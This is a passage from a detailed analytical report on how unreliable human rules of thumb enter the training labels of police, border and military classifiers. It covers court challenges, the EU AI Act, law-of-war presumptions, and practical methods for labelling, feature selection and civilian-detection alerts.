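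*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example in which three judges decide whether people were negligent. The judge who finds the most people liable makes 20 false findings, while the one who finds the fewest liable makes 180. Subtracting the second judge's decisions from the first's would not isolate borderline cases, because the two make different kinds of mistakes.

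An auditor can look for signs that two shifts rank people differently. If the strict shift refers everyone the lenient shift does, it should refer at least as many travellers over the age of 70. Suppose instead that the lenient shift referred 60 of them and the strict shift 40. Unless chance explains the gap, the two shifts must rank people differently. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues develop a formal version of this check, but expect it to catch only large differences in ranking. Smaller ones need not ruin the comparison. They also cite a study of panels of judges, which found that disagreements about ranking were frequent but too small to bias the results much.

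### When nobody will learn the truth

A missile strike can destroy the evidence and prevents the person from doing whatever the analysts had predicted, whereas searching a suitcase doesn't change what is in it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats a decision's effect on the outcome as a separate problem from selective labels, and a strike causes both problems.

Suppose a force has killed 100 people whom its analysts labelled as combatants. Investigators establish that 20 were combatants and 30 were civilians, but can't determine the status of the other 50. The precision of the labels (the share that were correct) is therefore between 20% and 70%. Leaving out the unknown cases gives 40%, which is correct only if the same share of them were combatants. Counting them all as combatants gives 70%. Auditors should report the range and the number of unknown cases.

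Doctors have a similar problem after cardiac arrest. If they withdraw life support because recovery seems unlikely, the patient dies and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients. For 1,429 of them, limits on treatment or another fatal event made it impossible to know whether they would have recovered. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery with continued treatment.

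The researchers then scored their models separately on patients with known outcomes and on the unknowable cases. Two models did equally well on a common measure, each with about an 88% chance of ranking a patient who recovered above one who didn't. But on the unknowable cases, one model's estimates differed from the experts' by 41 percentage points on average, and the other's by only five. The model closer to the experts gave much less accurate probabilities for patients with known outcomes. Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as informed opinion, and the trade-off between the two scores as a choice developers should make openly.

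An auditor of strikes could use this design by asking several analysts to estimate separately how likely each unidentified person was to be a combatant. The analysts should come from outside the unit and see the evidence without the original label. Their estimates would show how uncertain a case is, and wide disagreement would be a reason not to train on it. Even if the analysts all agreed, their estimates would be weaker evidence than a hospital record, a payroll or an interview with the family.

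The evidence needed to check a label may be in secret records that outsiders can't see. An auditor who has a security clearance and doesn't answer to the unit can still trace a random sample of labels and publish only the totals: how many labels were sampled, how many the evidence confirmed or contradicted, and how many had no evidence either way.

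## Challenging a label or a flag from outside

An auditor with a security clearance can ask an agency for the files behind a label, but the labeled person often can't find out whether those files exist. Journalists, campaign groups, regulators, other governments and analysts inside the agency can each get some of the evidence, and their challenges have had very different results.

### Two journalists and the kill list

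In March 2017 Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist named in the SKYNET slides, sued the US government together with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American reporting from rebel-held Syria. Both believed the government had put them on a list of people approved for killing. They wanted their names removed, or at least a chance to rebut the evidence.

To sue in a US federal court, a person needs standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. In June 2018, in *Zaidan v. Trump*, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed Zaidan's claim for lack of standing. She let him cite a leaked document, over the government's objection that it might still be classified, and accepted that SKYNET had identified him as a potential terrorist. But she held that it was speculation to conclude that he was also on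 the kill list. He had not named anyone from the SKYNET results whom the United States later attacked.

Kareem instead relied on his own account that five air attacks narrowly missed him between June and August 2016, at least one of them involving a Hellfire missile, which US drones carry. Collyer let three of Kareem's six claims go ahead, including the claim that he had a right to due process before his government tried to kill him.

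The two sides then spent two months trying to settle. The government offered to read a written statement from Kareem and consider whether officials had decided to target him or were thinking of doing so. He declined and asked to see what they already had, so that he would know what to rebut.

When Kareem requested evidence, the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence if disclosure could endanger national security. Collyer (2019), in *Zaidan et al v. Trump et al*, called his need for the information "unquestionably strong" but dismissed the case, because in a civil suit no need can outweigh a valid claim of privilege. As the plaintiff, Kareem did not have the right to evidence that he would have had if the government had prosecuted him for terrorism. It would then have had to disclose any classified information material to his defence, with safeguards,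 or drop the charges.

An appeals court ended the case without ruling on state secrets. Henderson (2021), writing for three judges in *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Cheri Haspel*, threw out the 2019 decision because Kareem had never had standing. The judges reasoned that so many governments and armed groups were fighting around Idlib and Aleppo that the near misses did not plausibly show that the United States was responsible, or that the attackers were aiming at him. To establish standing, Kareem needed evidence of how the government had labelled him, which was the evidence he was suing to obtain.

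### Suing for records

In the United States, journalists have learned more by suing for records than Zaidan and Kareem did by suing over the list. Someone who requests records under the Freedom of Information Act doesn't have to show that the government has harmed them. Through lawsuits under the act, journalists obtained the investigation of the Kabul strike and the military's assessment of the Barisha strike, and learned which cues the analysts and troops had relied on. But they received the first more than a year after the strike and the second more than three years after. Requests about Project Maven have failed, and the public learned how the NSA made SKYNET's labels only through a leak.

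Patrick Breyer, then a German member of the European Parliament, sued for documents about iBorderCtrl, the EU-funded lie-detection project. The agency that managed its grant had withheld many of them to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency could not treat general discussion of the ethics and legality of automated lie detection as a trade secret, but could keep details of the project's own tools confidential. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected his appeal in September 2023.

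An auditor would mainly want details that the agency could withhold, such as how the developers labelled and tested the interviews. The best public account of these details is a paper that the project's researchers chose to publish.

### Passenger data and the Dutch border police

European campaigners have had more success by challenging a screening rule directly, without having to prove that it flagged anyone in particular. In Belgium, the group Ligue des droits humains asked the Constitutional Court to annul a 2016 law that required carriers to hand over passengers' booking data. The law implemented an EU directive under which national units compare each booking with databases and written risk criteria. The Belgian court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in June 2022.

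The judgment cites a rare figure for how such flags perform. When staff reviewed the people the automated checks had flagged in 2018 and 2019, they found that at least five in six were false matches. Precision was therefore at most about 17%, and a reviewer's confirmation doesn't prove that a match was right.

In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that states may use the directive's powers only as far as strictly necessary, and may not apply them to all flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Patrick Breyer's *Court ruling on passenger data* notes that states also generally may not keep data on passengers from outside the EU for more than six months.

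In the passage that IEU Monitoring reproduces, the court also barred the units from using machine learning that can change the assessment process "without human intervention or review". The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and criteria that a program can rewrite by itself are not pre-determined. The judges also worried that an opaque program could make it impossible to work out why it had flagged a passenger, leaving the passenger no effective way to challenge the flag.

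Some lawyers call this a de facto ban on machine learning, but it may leave a gap. Suppose developers train a model on past refusals, freeze it, and turn its patterns into written criteria that an official approves. Nothing then changes without human review, yet the criteria still contain the earlier officials' rules of thumb. The court did add some protection against this by requiring that criteria not discriminate, that they take account of circumstances both for and against a passenger, and that a person review every match.

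In October 2023 the Belgian court annulled parts of the law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the directive itself survived. The case changed what states may do, but it did not make any state's criteria public.

A Dutch case concerned a cue that was already known. Border police stopped Mpanzu Bamenga, a local councillor, at Eindhoven airport in 2018. By his account, they later said he had matched a profile of Nigerian money smugglers as men who walked fast, dressed neatly and did not look Dutch. Bamenga, another citizen, Amnesty International and other groups sued the state. A district court ruled in 2021 that officers could use ethnicity as one factor among several. In February 2023 the court of appeal in The Hague reversed this and barred border police from using ethnicity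 to select people for these immigration checks, even alongside other factors.

The ruling applies to new checks, but a classifier trained on records of earlier checks could still reproduce the forbidden rule through proxies such as nationality.

### The regulator and London's Gangs Matrix

A data regulator can demand records without first proving what is in them. London's police set up the Gangs Matrix in 2012, after the city's 2011 riots, and rated each person on it red, amber or green. The Information Commissioner, the UK's data regulator, investigated after Amnesty International raised concerns. In November 2018 it issued an enforcement notice that gave the force six months to make changes.

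The regulator accepted that police had a valid reason to keep such a list. But it found that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders, and that police shared it too widely. Some boroughs also kept informal lists of people police had removed from the Matrix. Anyone who corrects a label therefore has to trace its copies and any classifier trained on it before the correction.

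The notice dealt mostly with how police kept and shared the data, and less with whether the people listed were in gangs. Awate Suleman, a musician who feared he was on the list, and the group UNJUST UK later took the police to court with help from the rights organisation Liberty. In November 2022, shortly before the hearing, the police settled. They accepted that the Matrix had breached the right to private life, and agreed to remove more than a thousand people they rated least likely to commit violence. They also agreed to normally tell people who asked whether they were listed.

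Police closed the Matrix in February 2024 and adopted a different way of ranking violent offenders. Because police settled the legal challenge, no judge examined how officers had decided that someone was in a gang. The Home Office had also avoided a ruling when it withdrew its visa tool.

### What the EU's AI Act bans and exempts

The AI Act treats similar software differently depending on who uses it and for what:

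| Use | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Article 5 bans this; the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 |
| Supporting an officer's assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime | Outside that ban; may fall under the high-risk rules |
| Predicting where crimes will happen | Outside that ban, unless the system also profiles individuals |
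| Lie detection by police or border officials | Not banned as such; high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Any use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Article 2 exempts it |

The word "solely" in the first row could allow a force to argue that a score falls outside the ban because it also uses evidence from an investigation. An auditor would then have to check whether that evidence is independent of the profile, because, as California's gang records show, one officer's impression can appear in a file under several headings.

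The EU postponed the high-risk rules in an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new date for systems in the policing and border categories. The regulation also added bans that began to apply on 2 December 2026, but these concern intimate images and material depicting child sexual abuse.

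The most useful part of the Act for an auditor of labels is Article 10, one of the postponed rules. It will require developers of high-risk systems to manage how they label their data and to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A developer who uses arrests as a measure of crime, for example, would have to say so. But police and border agencies will register their systems in a section of the EU database that the public can't see, so outsiders will still depend on regulators to read those statements.

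The national security exemption depends on how an agency uses a system. If a company sells the same product to an army and a police force, the Act can cover the police force's use but not the army's.

### Doubt, precautions and new weapons

In war, the main rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed but never ratified it.

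| Article | What it requires | US position |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | In case of doubt whether a person is a civilian, treat them as one | The Pentagon rejected a legal presumption until 2023, then adopted its own version |
| 57 | Do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it is not | Accepts a duty under customary law to take feasible precautions to verify targets |
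| 36 | Determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal | Reviews new weapons under its own policy, which dates from 1974 |

In its earlier Law of War Manual, which Just Security quotes, the Pentagon objected that presuming people to be civilians could require commanders to be more certain than is realistic in war. The Pentagon changed this position in July 2023. *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (Lieber Institute, 2023), an announcement by the department's general counsel, describes a legal duty to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The manual gives the department's view, not necessarily the whole government's.

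Under the revised wording, commanders may still act on a good-faith assessment of the information they have, and the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* notes that an attack can be lawful despite some doubt. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, considers the changes significant but says they create confusion about how to apply them. Neither the treaty nor the manual specifies how likely it must be that someone is a fighter before they can be attacked.

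Article 36 reviews have other limits. It is debatable whether software that only recommends people to an officer counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. Governments don't have to publish their reviews, and retraining can make a review out of date. During the 2021 Gaza war, Unit 8200 updated its systems far too often for lawyers and engineers to review each version thoroughly.

### Whether a learned label can settle the doubt

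Just Security finds no particular legal reason to treat a phone-metadata score as different in kind from an informant's tip. Both can be wrong, and what matters legally is how much weight a commander gives them. But belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target, and whether a civilian has lost protection by taking part in the fighting depends on what that person did. A label such as "affiliated with Hamas" could therefore be accurate for a tax clerk without showing whether the clerk is a lawful target.

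When the label matches the legal category, the commander still needs to know how often the flags are right. In the roadside example, only 9 of 109 were, or about 8%. That leaves a large doubt, and an official 1987 commentary on the protocol advises commanders to seek more information even if there is "only slight doubt".

Further evidence can raise the probability that a flagged person is a bomber above about 8%, if it is independent of the flag. Suppose an intercepted call is ten times as likely to sound suspicious if the person is a bomber. Among flagged people with such a call, there would be 90 bombers for every 100 innocent people, which raises the probability to 47%. A second independent source of the same strength would raise it to 90%. If the only further evidence is another analyst who watches the same clip and applies the same rule about night digging, the probability stays close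 to 8%.

A status label that a classifier learned from cues can therefore give a force a reason to look further, but it can't by itself meet the duty to verify, mainly because usually nobody knows how often such labels are correct. An object label such as "rocket launcher" could be much stronger evidence if developers had tested it on sites that people later inspected, although the force would still have to check whether civilians were nearby.

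### Other governments

States owe these treaty duties to each other, so another government can invoke them to demand an explanation, or to refuse to share intelligence or provide bases. It may also have to consider its own responsibility. Relatives of two Yemenis killed by a US drone strike in 2012 sued Germany because the US air base at Ramstein relays signals for drones. In July 2025 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the state can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a serious danger of systematic violations of the law of war and a sufficient connection to Germany. The court did not find such a danger, so it rejected the complaint.

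Governments can also press each other in private, but only if they attend the meetings. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting at NATO headquarters, although it had co-founded the effort.

### Analysts inside the system

An analyst inside an agency may be able to see the original material, the label and the classifier's flag. In the United States, an intelligence directive called ICD 203 gives that analyst a standard to cite. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. Applied to a SKYNET flag, those requirements might produce a note like this:

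| Requirement | What the analyst could write |
|---|---|
| Source quality | Training used seven known pairs of phone and SIM identities, plus numbers from a word search that did not confirm who was a courier |
| Uncertainty | If 100 of the 55 million selectors belong to couriers, about one flag in 100 is right |
| Evidence and assumption | The phone travelled to Peshawar and Lahore; "courier" is an inference |
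| Alternatives | The user could be a trader, a driver or a journalist |

A commander who received only the word "courier" would see none of this. Analysts tend to simplify in the same way, fully accepting or fully rejecting doubtful evidence, because several probabilities are hard to track at once. Knowing about this habit is not enough to prevent it, so the note should also list the evidence that would count against the label and record whether anyone has looked for it.

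Even careful wording can mislead. Under ICD 203, "likely" can mean a 55% chance. If 100 people each had a 55% chance of being fighters, analysts could correctly label them all "likely" fighters, yet about 45 would not be fighters. Intelligence and operations staff have also used different terms for certainty. Before the Kabul strike, the officer who approved it heard that the team was "beyond reasonably certain" that the car matched the threat.

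An analyst also needs someone who will act on the objection. In Uruzgan and before the Minab strike, analysts' correct observations never reached the people who chose the targets. Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the US defence secretary cut the program against internal advice, though a backlash may lead him to restore part of it. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and built an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. With fewer staff and records, analysts will find it harder to compare a suspect rule with the results of past strikes.

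### US rules for national security AI

On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on national security AI and rescinded its associated guidance. That guidance had prohibited some uses and required agencies to assess the data behind systems with a high impact on people. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to adopt AI faster, test it, and follow the Constitution and privacy law. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for this, but specifies no check on training labels.

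The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and set the same deadline for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. It is unclear whether officials met the 3 September deadline. The governance policy should follow the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". Those rules call for human oversight and a way to appeal against decisions by high-impact systems, and how officials interpret that phrase could largely determine whether the same protections apply to national security systems. A separate annex is classified.

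The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as revoking certain Biden-era restrictions. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum's last clause matters most to a flagged person, because it states that the document creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

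### Which challenges worked

| Challenger | Case | Labels or cues it brought to light | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged people | Zaidan and Kareem | None | Nothing known |
| Leaker | SKYNET | The search rules and the steps that produced the labels | Nothing known |
| Journalists | Kabul and Barisha records | The cues behind each strike | Better public accounts, but no known change to labels |
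| Member of parliament | iBorderCtrl | Little about the tools | Slightly wider access to documents |
| Campaign group | EU passenger data | None, apart from the rate of false matches | Limits on data and self-learning systems |
| Citizens and campaign groups | Dutch border police | Ethnicity, already known from a complaint | A ban on using it in these checks |
| Campaign group | UK visa tool | The use of nationality, but not its weight | The Home Office withdrew the tool |
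| Regulator, then campaigners | Gangs Matrix | The mixing of victims and offenders | Removals, then closure |
| Relatives, through another state | Ramstein | None | A possible duty to protect, but no remedy |
| Analyst | Uruzgan | A correct assessment that the crew did not pass on | Nothing before the strike |

The leak and the records lawsuits revealed the most about labels but have no known effect on how agencies make them. Most cases that changed a system involved a general rule or a large database, and the challengers could win without learning why any particular person had received a label. All the successes concerned police, borders or immigration. In the military cases, people learned about mistakes mainly after someone had died.

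These cases are not a random sample, since an agency that corrects a label quietly leaves no court record. They do suggest that an outsider who wants to stop a practice has a better chance by challenging a written rule. To learn how developers made the labels, an outsider should look for research papers, released records or an auditor with access.

### The case for secrecy

Governments have a serious argument for keeping cues secret, because the people they are looking for can avoid a cue they know about. Suppose 80 of 100 couriers and 1,000 other people change phones every month. A flag based on that cue is right 7% of the time. Now suppose the agency publishes the cue and 60 of the 80 couriers stop changing phones, while the innocent people, who have no reason to stop, continue. The flag is then right 2% of the time, and the agency finds 20 couriers instead of 80.

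In Kareem's case, the acting defence secretary and the director of national intelligence argued that people who learn they are targets can change their behaviour to escape, and may work out how the agency was watching them. They also argued that the government can't safely tell only the people who are not on the list, because those who received no answer would know that they were on it.

The argument that disclosure helps people avoid detection is strongest for cues that are easy to change. A courier can keep using one handset but still has to make the journey, and a man can't change his age. The argument is also weaker for information that wouldn't help anyone avoid detection, such as how many labels are based on a search or a confession, how old the labels are, and how many in a random sample were wrong. London's police agreed to tell most people whether they were on the Matrix, although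 mistakes there have less severe consequences than in a war.

The EU court's passenger-data ruling lets authorities keep the criteria secret when they first deal with a flagged passenger, but they must explain how the system works well enough for that person to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security prevents it. Judge Collyer also read classified statements in private, but her task was to decide whether disclosure would be dangerous. Nobody tested whether the government had labelled Kareem a terrorist or, if it had, whether the label was true.

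## Keeping unreliable rules out of the training data

Courts and regulators usually act on a label only after it has caused harm. A project team can act much earlier, because most of the decisions that let a rule of thumb into a classifier come before training. A team restarting the invented roadside project, in which a man is digging at two in the morning, would face those decisions in roughly the following order.

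### Which labels to allow

The team first has to write the list of labels. It can keep labels for what the camera recorded, such as "person" and "digging", and leave out "bomb planting" and "combatant". An officer who needs to know whether a person digging is planting a bomb then has to decide that separately, and write down the decision and the evidence for and against it.

Commanders may object that they need to know about bombs, not digging, and an operator who sees "digging, 94%" may use the same rule of thumb to infer a bomb. Flagging only the digging is still an improvement, because a named person makes the inference and the software no longer attaches a percentage to it. But the benefit disappears if the screen has a "hostile" button beside every "digging" flag and the system stores the clicks as labels.

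The list also needs an "unknown" option, preferably with a reason. Labellers should be able to record whether the picture is too poor to read or clearly shows an act whose purpose they can't determine, because a better camera would help only in the first case.

Deleting the unknown clips from the test set makes a classifier look better than it is. Suppose labellers mark 300 of 1,000 clips "unknown", and the classifier gets 95% of the clear clips and half of the unknown ones right. It will score 95% if tested on the clear clips alone, but an operator who receives all 1,000 will get the right answer only 81.5% of the time. The team should keep unknown clips in the test set wherever a better source, such as an inspection, can supply the answer.

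### What to record with each label

A typical entry for the roadside clip might say only "Bomb planting. High confidence." A better one separates what the labeller saw from what the labeller concluded:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Visible | One person digs beside the road for 11 minutes and walks away |
| Purpose | Unknown |
| Evidence | Infrared video from one drone; nobody inspected the hole |
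| Rule considered | Night diggers plant bombs; untested |
| Innocent explanations | Irrigation or road repair; nobody checked |
| Author | Labeller 14, working alone, before seeing any other label |
| Dates | Event on 3 May, label on 9 May |
| Expiry | None for the digging; any claim about the site lapses after 30 days |
| Permitted use | May train "digging"; may not train "bomb planting" |

The field that records the rule behind each label saves the most work later, because if someone tests the rule and finds it unreliable, the team can withdraw the labels that relied on it and keep the rest. At 40 seconds a clip, filling in the extra fields for 40,000 clips would take about 440 hours, although software can fill in the dates and the author. If a source is secret, the entry can point to a restricted file.

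Labels on places and people, unlike labels on past events, need expiry dates because a building's use or a person's membership of a group can change. An expiry date alone may not prevent a mistake like the strike on the school in Minab. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the targeting platform had built-in alerts to recheck old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency".

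If the sources are right, an expiry date that only triggers a warning is too weak. A stricter system would remove an expired entry from both the target list and the training data until someone renewed it. But many entries could lapse just when a force needs them. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Rechecking 1,000 targets at half an hour each would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts.

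The United States and Israel chose when to start this war, so their analysts could have spread the work over the preceding weeks, which a force under surprise attack could not have done. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that forces commonly rely on outdated imagery, but that the first image of a target is "just the start" of a targeter's work. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of the old data as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

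The system should also log which programs read each label. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that investigators had to examine whether AI tools were to blame for the mistake. A log could show whether a program passed on the old entry and who saw it afterwards.

### Choosing examples without the model's inputs

SKYNET's developers kept phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns and then trained a classifier that measured travel. To avoid this circularity, whoever picks the examples should not select them by anything the classifier will measure. The roadside classifier measures the time of night and the distance from the road, so the team should draw clips at random from all stops near roads, by day and by night. The "bomber" labels should come from a separate source, such as bomb-clearance teams' reports.

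The source of the labels also has to be independent of the cue analysts use. If clearance teams inspected only holes that analysts reported because someone dug them at night, the classifier will learn that bombers never work by day, even if every "bomber" label is correct. The training data needs to include inspections of some holes that nobody found suspicious.

Video labellers have to work from the same images as the classifier. This does little harm to a label such as "truck", because a clear image is usually enough to tell whether the label is right. It does much more harm to "bomber", because the image isn't enough and the labeller is likely to rely on a rule of thumb.

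Random selection also yields few positive examples. If one person in a thousand is a bomber, 10,000 clips contain about ten bombers. The team can use the cue to search for more, provided it records how likely each clip was to be selected and corrects for that in training.

### Managing the people who label

People who search for something rare tend to answer "no" too often, so labellers miss more of the rare cases and raise fewer false alarms. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) first reanalysed laboratory data in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous "blasts" and other cells. When blasts made up 10% of the pictures, the students missed 51% of them. Taking a majority vote of seven made this worse, because voting reinforces the most common answer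 even when it is wrong.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Blasts always made up 20% of the unlabelled images. The app mixed in feedback images, which showed users the correct answer and determined who won prizes. Blasts made up 20% of the feedback images for some groups and 50% for others. Within each condition, some users answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

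Users who received the balanced feedback missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms. Everyone saw the same mix of unlabelled images, so the feedback had changed how readily people said "yes".

The researchers also tried to correct the stated probabilities afterwards, by comparing users' answers on the feedback images with the truth. If p is the stated probability and q the corrected one, then

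ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) = α × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + β

α controls how far answers move towards 0% or 100%, and β shifts them all up or down. With invented values of 3 for α and 2.8 for β, a stated 36% becomes 75% and a stated 10% becomes 2%.

Results for the groups that received 20% feedback depended heavily on where the researchers applied the correction:

| Labels | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
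| Individuals, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Individuals, each corrected separately | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes-or-no votes | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually and again as a group | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting each person separately made the answers worse, possibly because each person had seen too few feedback images. The averages of these corrected answers were also much too low. About three-quarters of the images with a nine-person average between 29% and 43% showed blasts. The group correction moved many of these averages above 50%. Image classifiers trained on each set of labels mostly repeated the errors in those labels. Those trained on the yes-or-no votes missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the votes themselves missed.

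This may not fully apply to military imagery. The prevalence effect also appears in airport baggage screening, but Epping and colleagues tested one medical task and caution that the effect may differ in security work. Their "rare" cases made up a fifth of the images, which makes them 200 times as common as the roadside bombers. At that rate, with 9% misses and 3% false alarms, 88% of the positive labels are correct. If the same error rates held with one bomber per thousand people, only 3% would be correct.

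Balanced feedback could suit a team labelling children near a target, where failing to spot a child can be fatal. For threats, it would probably lead to more innocent people being labelled as threats in the training data. Both methods also require feedback images with known answers. Staged exercises can provide these for "rifle" or "child", but usually not for "combatant". If supervisors use the unit's old labels as the correct answers, the feedback will teach new labellers the old rule.

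### Choosing the features

Dropping a feature can make a classifier better at predicting the truth. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people who have the same arrest record but live in areas with different levels of policing. The table illustrates this example with invented numbers, on the assumption that the average person in both areas commits ten offences in a given period and that people with unusual records move halfway back to that average in the next one.

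| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Offences that lead to arrest | 40% | 20% |
| Past arrests | 4 | 4 |
| Past offences | 10 | 20 |
| Expected future offences | 10 | 15 |
| Expected future arrests | 4 | 3 |

Given where two people live, a model trained to predict arrests will rate the one in the heavily policed area as the greater risk, even though the other will commit 50% more offences. Without that information, the model gives both the same score, which is still wrong but better than ranking them in the wrong order.

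The researchers found the same effect in data on a US health programme for patients with complex needs, using an artificial copy of the records to protect patients' privacy. Two models predicted future medical costs as a proxy for need. One used 150 features, including past costs and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the second model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients, who tend to have lower costs than equally ill white patients.

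In a security system, the first features to question are those that affect whether someone gets a label, such as nationality, neighbourhood or earlier stops. Deciding which ones to drop is hard without knowing the correct labels. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) instead proposes giving the model only criteria that experts consider relevant.

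Researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then deliberately biased the training labels, raising men's scores and lowering women's by up to 2.5 points on average. Their standard models used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software computes from a document. Given the embeddings of one man's and one woman's applications, a model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and similar clues, it could still do so 81% of the time. With the largest bias in the labels, a model based on the embeddings selected almost no women for the top fifth of applicants.

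The alternative model used 396 criteria drawn up with the admissions staff, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. A language model scored every application on each criterion. The applicants selected this way had the best true scores and the most balanced mix of men and women. Adding the embeddings to the criteria improved predictions of the biased labels but worsened predictions of the true scores.

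Isley and colleagues acknowledge that writing such a list takes time and expertise, and that biased labels can still distort how much weight the model gives to a legitimate criterion. Leaving out group membership can also do harm where it is relevant, as in some medical decisions.

Admissions officers' criteria largely determine the scores that the researchers treated as the truth, so a list of those criteria was bound to capture most of what went into the scores. But in security work, whether a man is planting a bomb doesn't depend on what analysts look for. If their list includes "digs at night" and the labels come from the same rule, the classifier will reproduce that rule. An expert list can keep out irrelevant details such as a driver's nationality, but the team still has to test each criterion against outcomes.

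### Replacing opinions with checked outcomes

The most reliable remedy is to find out what really happened in at least some cases. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that even a set of true labels too small for training can help developers choose features. The roadside team could have specialists inspect a random sample of holes, then compare models with and without the time of night as a feature. If inspection is impossible, the team can simulate the true labels under several plausible assumptions and check whether the same model performs best each time.

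A check may take only minutes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a report by the US research organisation CNA, describes a helicopter crew that saw two people digging in a road and suspected a bomb. Because nothing required an immediate attack, the crew moved to another angle, saw that both were children, and held fire. The second view supports the label "child" but doesn't establish why they were digging, so the clip would also need the label "purpose unknown".

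Inspecting roads for bombs can be dangerous, so troops tend to do it where the roads are safest. A model tested only on those roads may fail in districts where bombs are more common. The team should therefore report where its inspection results came from. It should also record "no bomb found" instead of "no bomb", since inspectors can miss one.

### Training software to find civilians instead

A military could train software to recognize the people and places it must not attack, instead of training it to look for enemies. Lewis and Ilachinski argue for this on the basis of CNA's study of about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. In about half the incidents in Afghanistan, the supposed target was itself civilian, so a more precise weapon would not have helped. US forces had assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target.

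Some of the alerts they propose use labels that are much easier to check than "combatant":

| Proposed alert | What the label records | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| New arrival near a target | Another person is in view | Look at the images |
| Protected symbol | A red cross or red crescent is visible | Look at the images or visit the site |
| Swapped vehicle | This is not the vehicle the crew was following | Test on vehicles whose routes are known |
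| Changed scene | Something differs from the earlier image | Compare the two images |
| Civilian pattern of life | Someone's movements fit civilian work | Records or interviews; seldom from video |

The alert for new arrivals largely avoids the problem, because it doesn't require anyone to decide who is a civilian. Recognising a symbol doesn't require that decision either, although a crew using infrared may not be able to make out the symbol's colour, and a hospital can lose its protection if fighters misuse it. The pattern-of-life alert does require that decision. The car that the US military attacked in Kabul in 2021 had stopped at an aid organisation's office. Lewis and Ilachinski note that analysts had a process for linking cars to suspected threats but no matching process for signs of civilian life. Giving them one would make the evidence less one-sided, but cues such as "visits an aid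 office" would need testing too.

"Civilian" would also be a status label. Suppose analysts readily apply it to women and children but seldom to men, and a classifier learns to recognise 90% of the women and children and 10% of the civilian men. In a group of 20 civilians, made up of eight women and children and 12 men, it would mark about eight people as civilians. If the operator took a missing mark as a sign that someone was a fighter, the 12 or so people left unmarked would be in greater danger than without the classifier. Screens should therefore never display "no civilians detected" as a clearance to fire.

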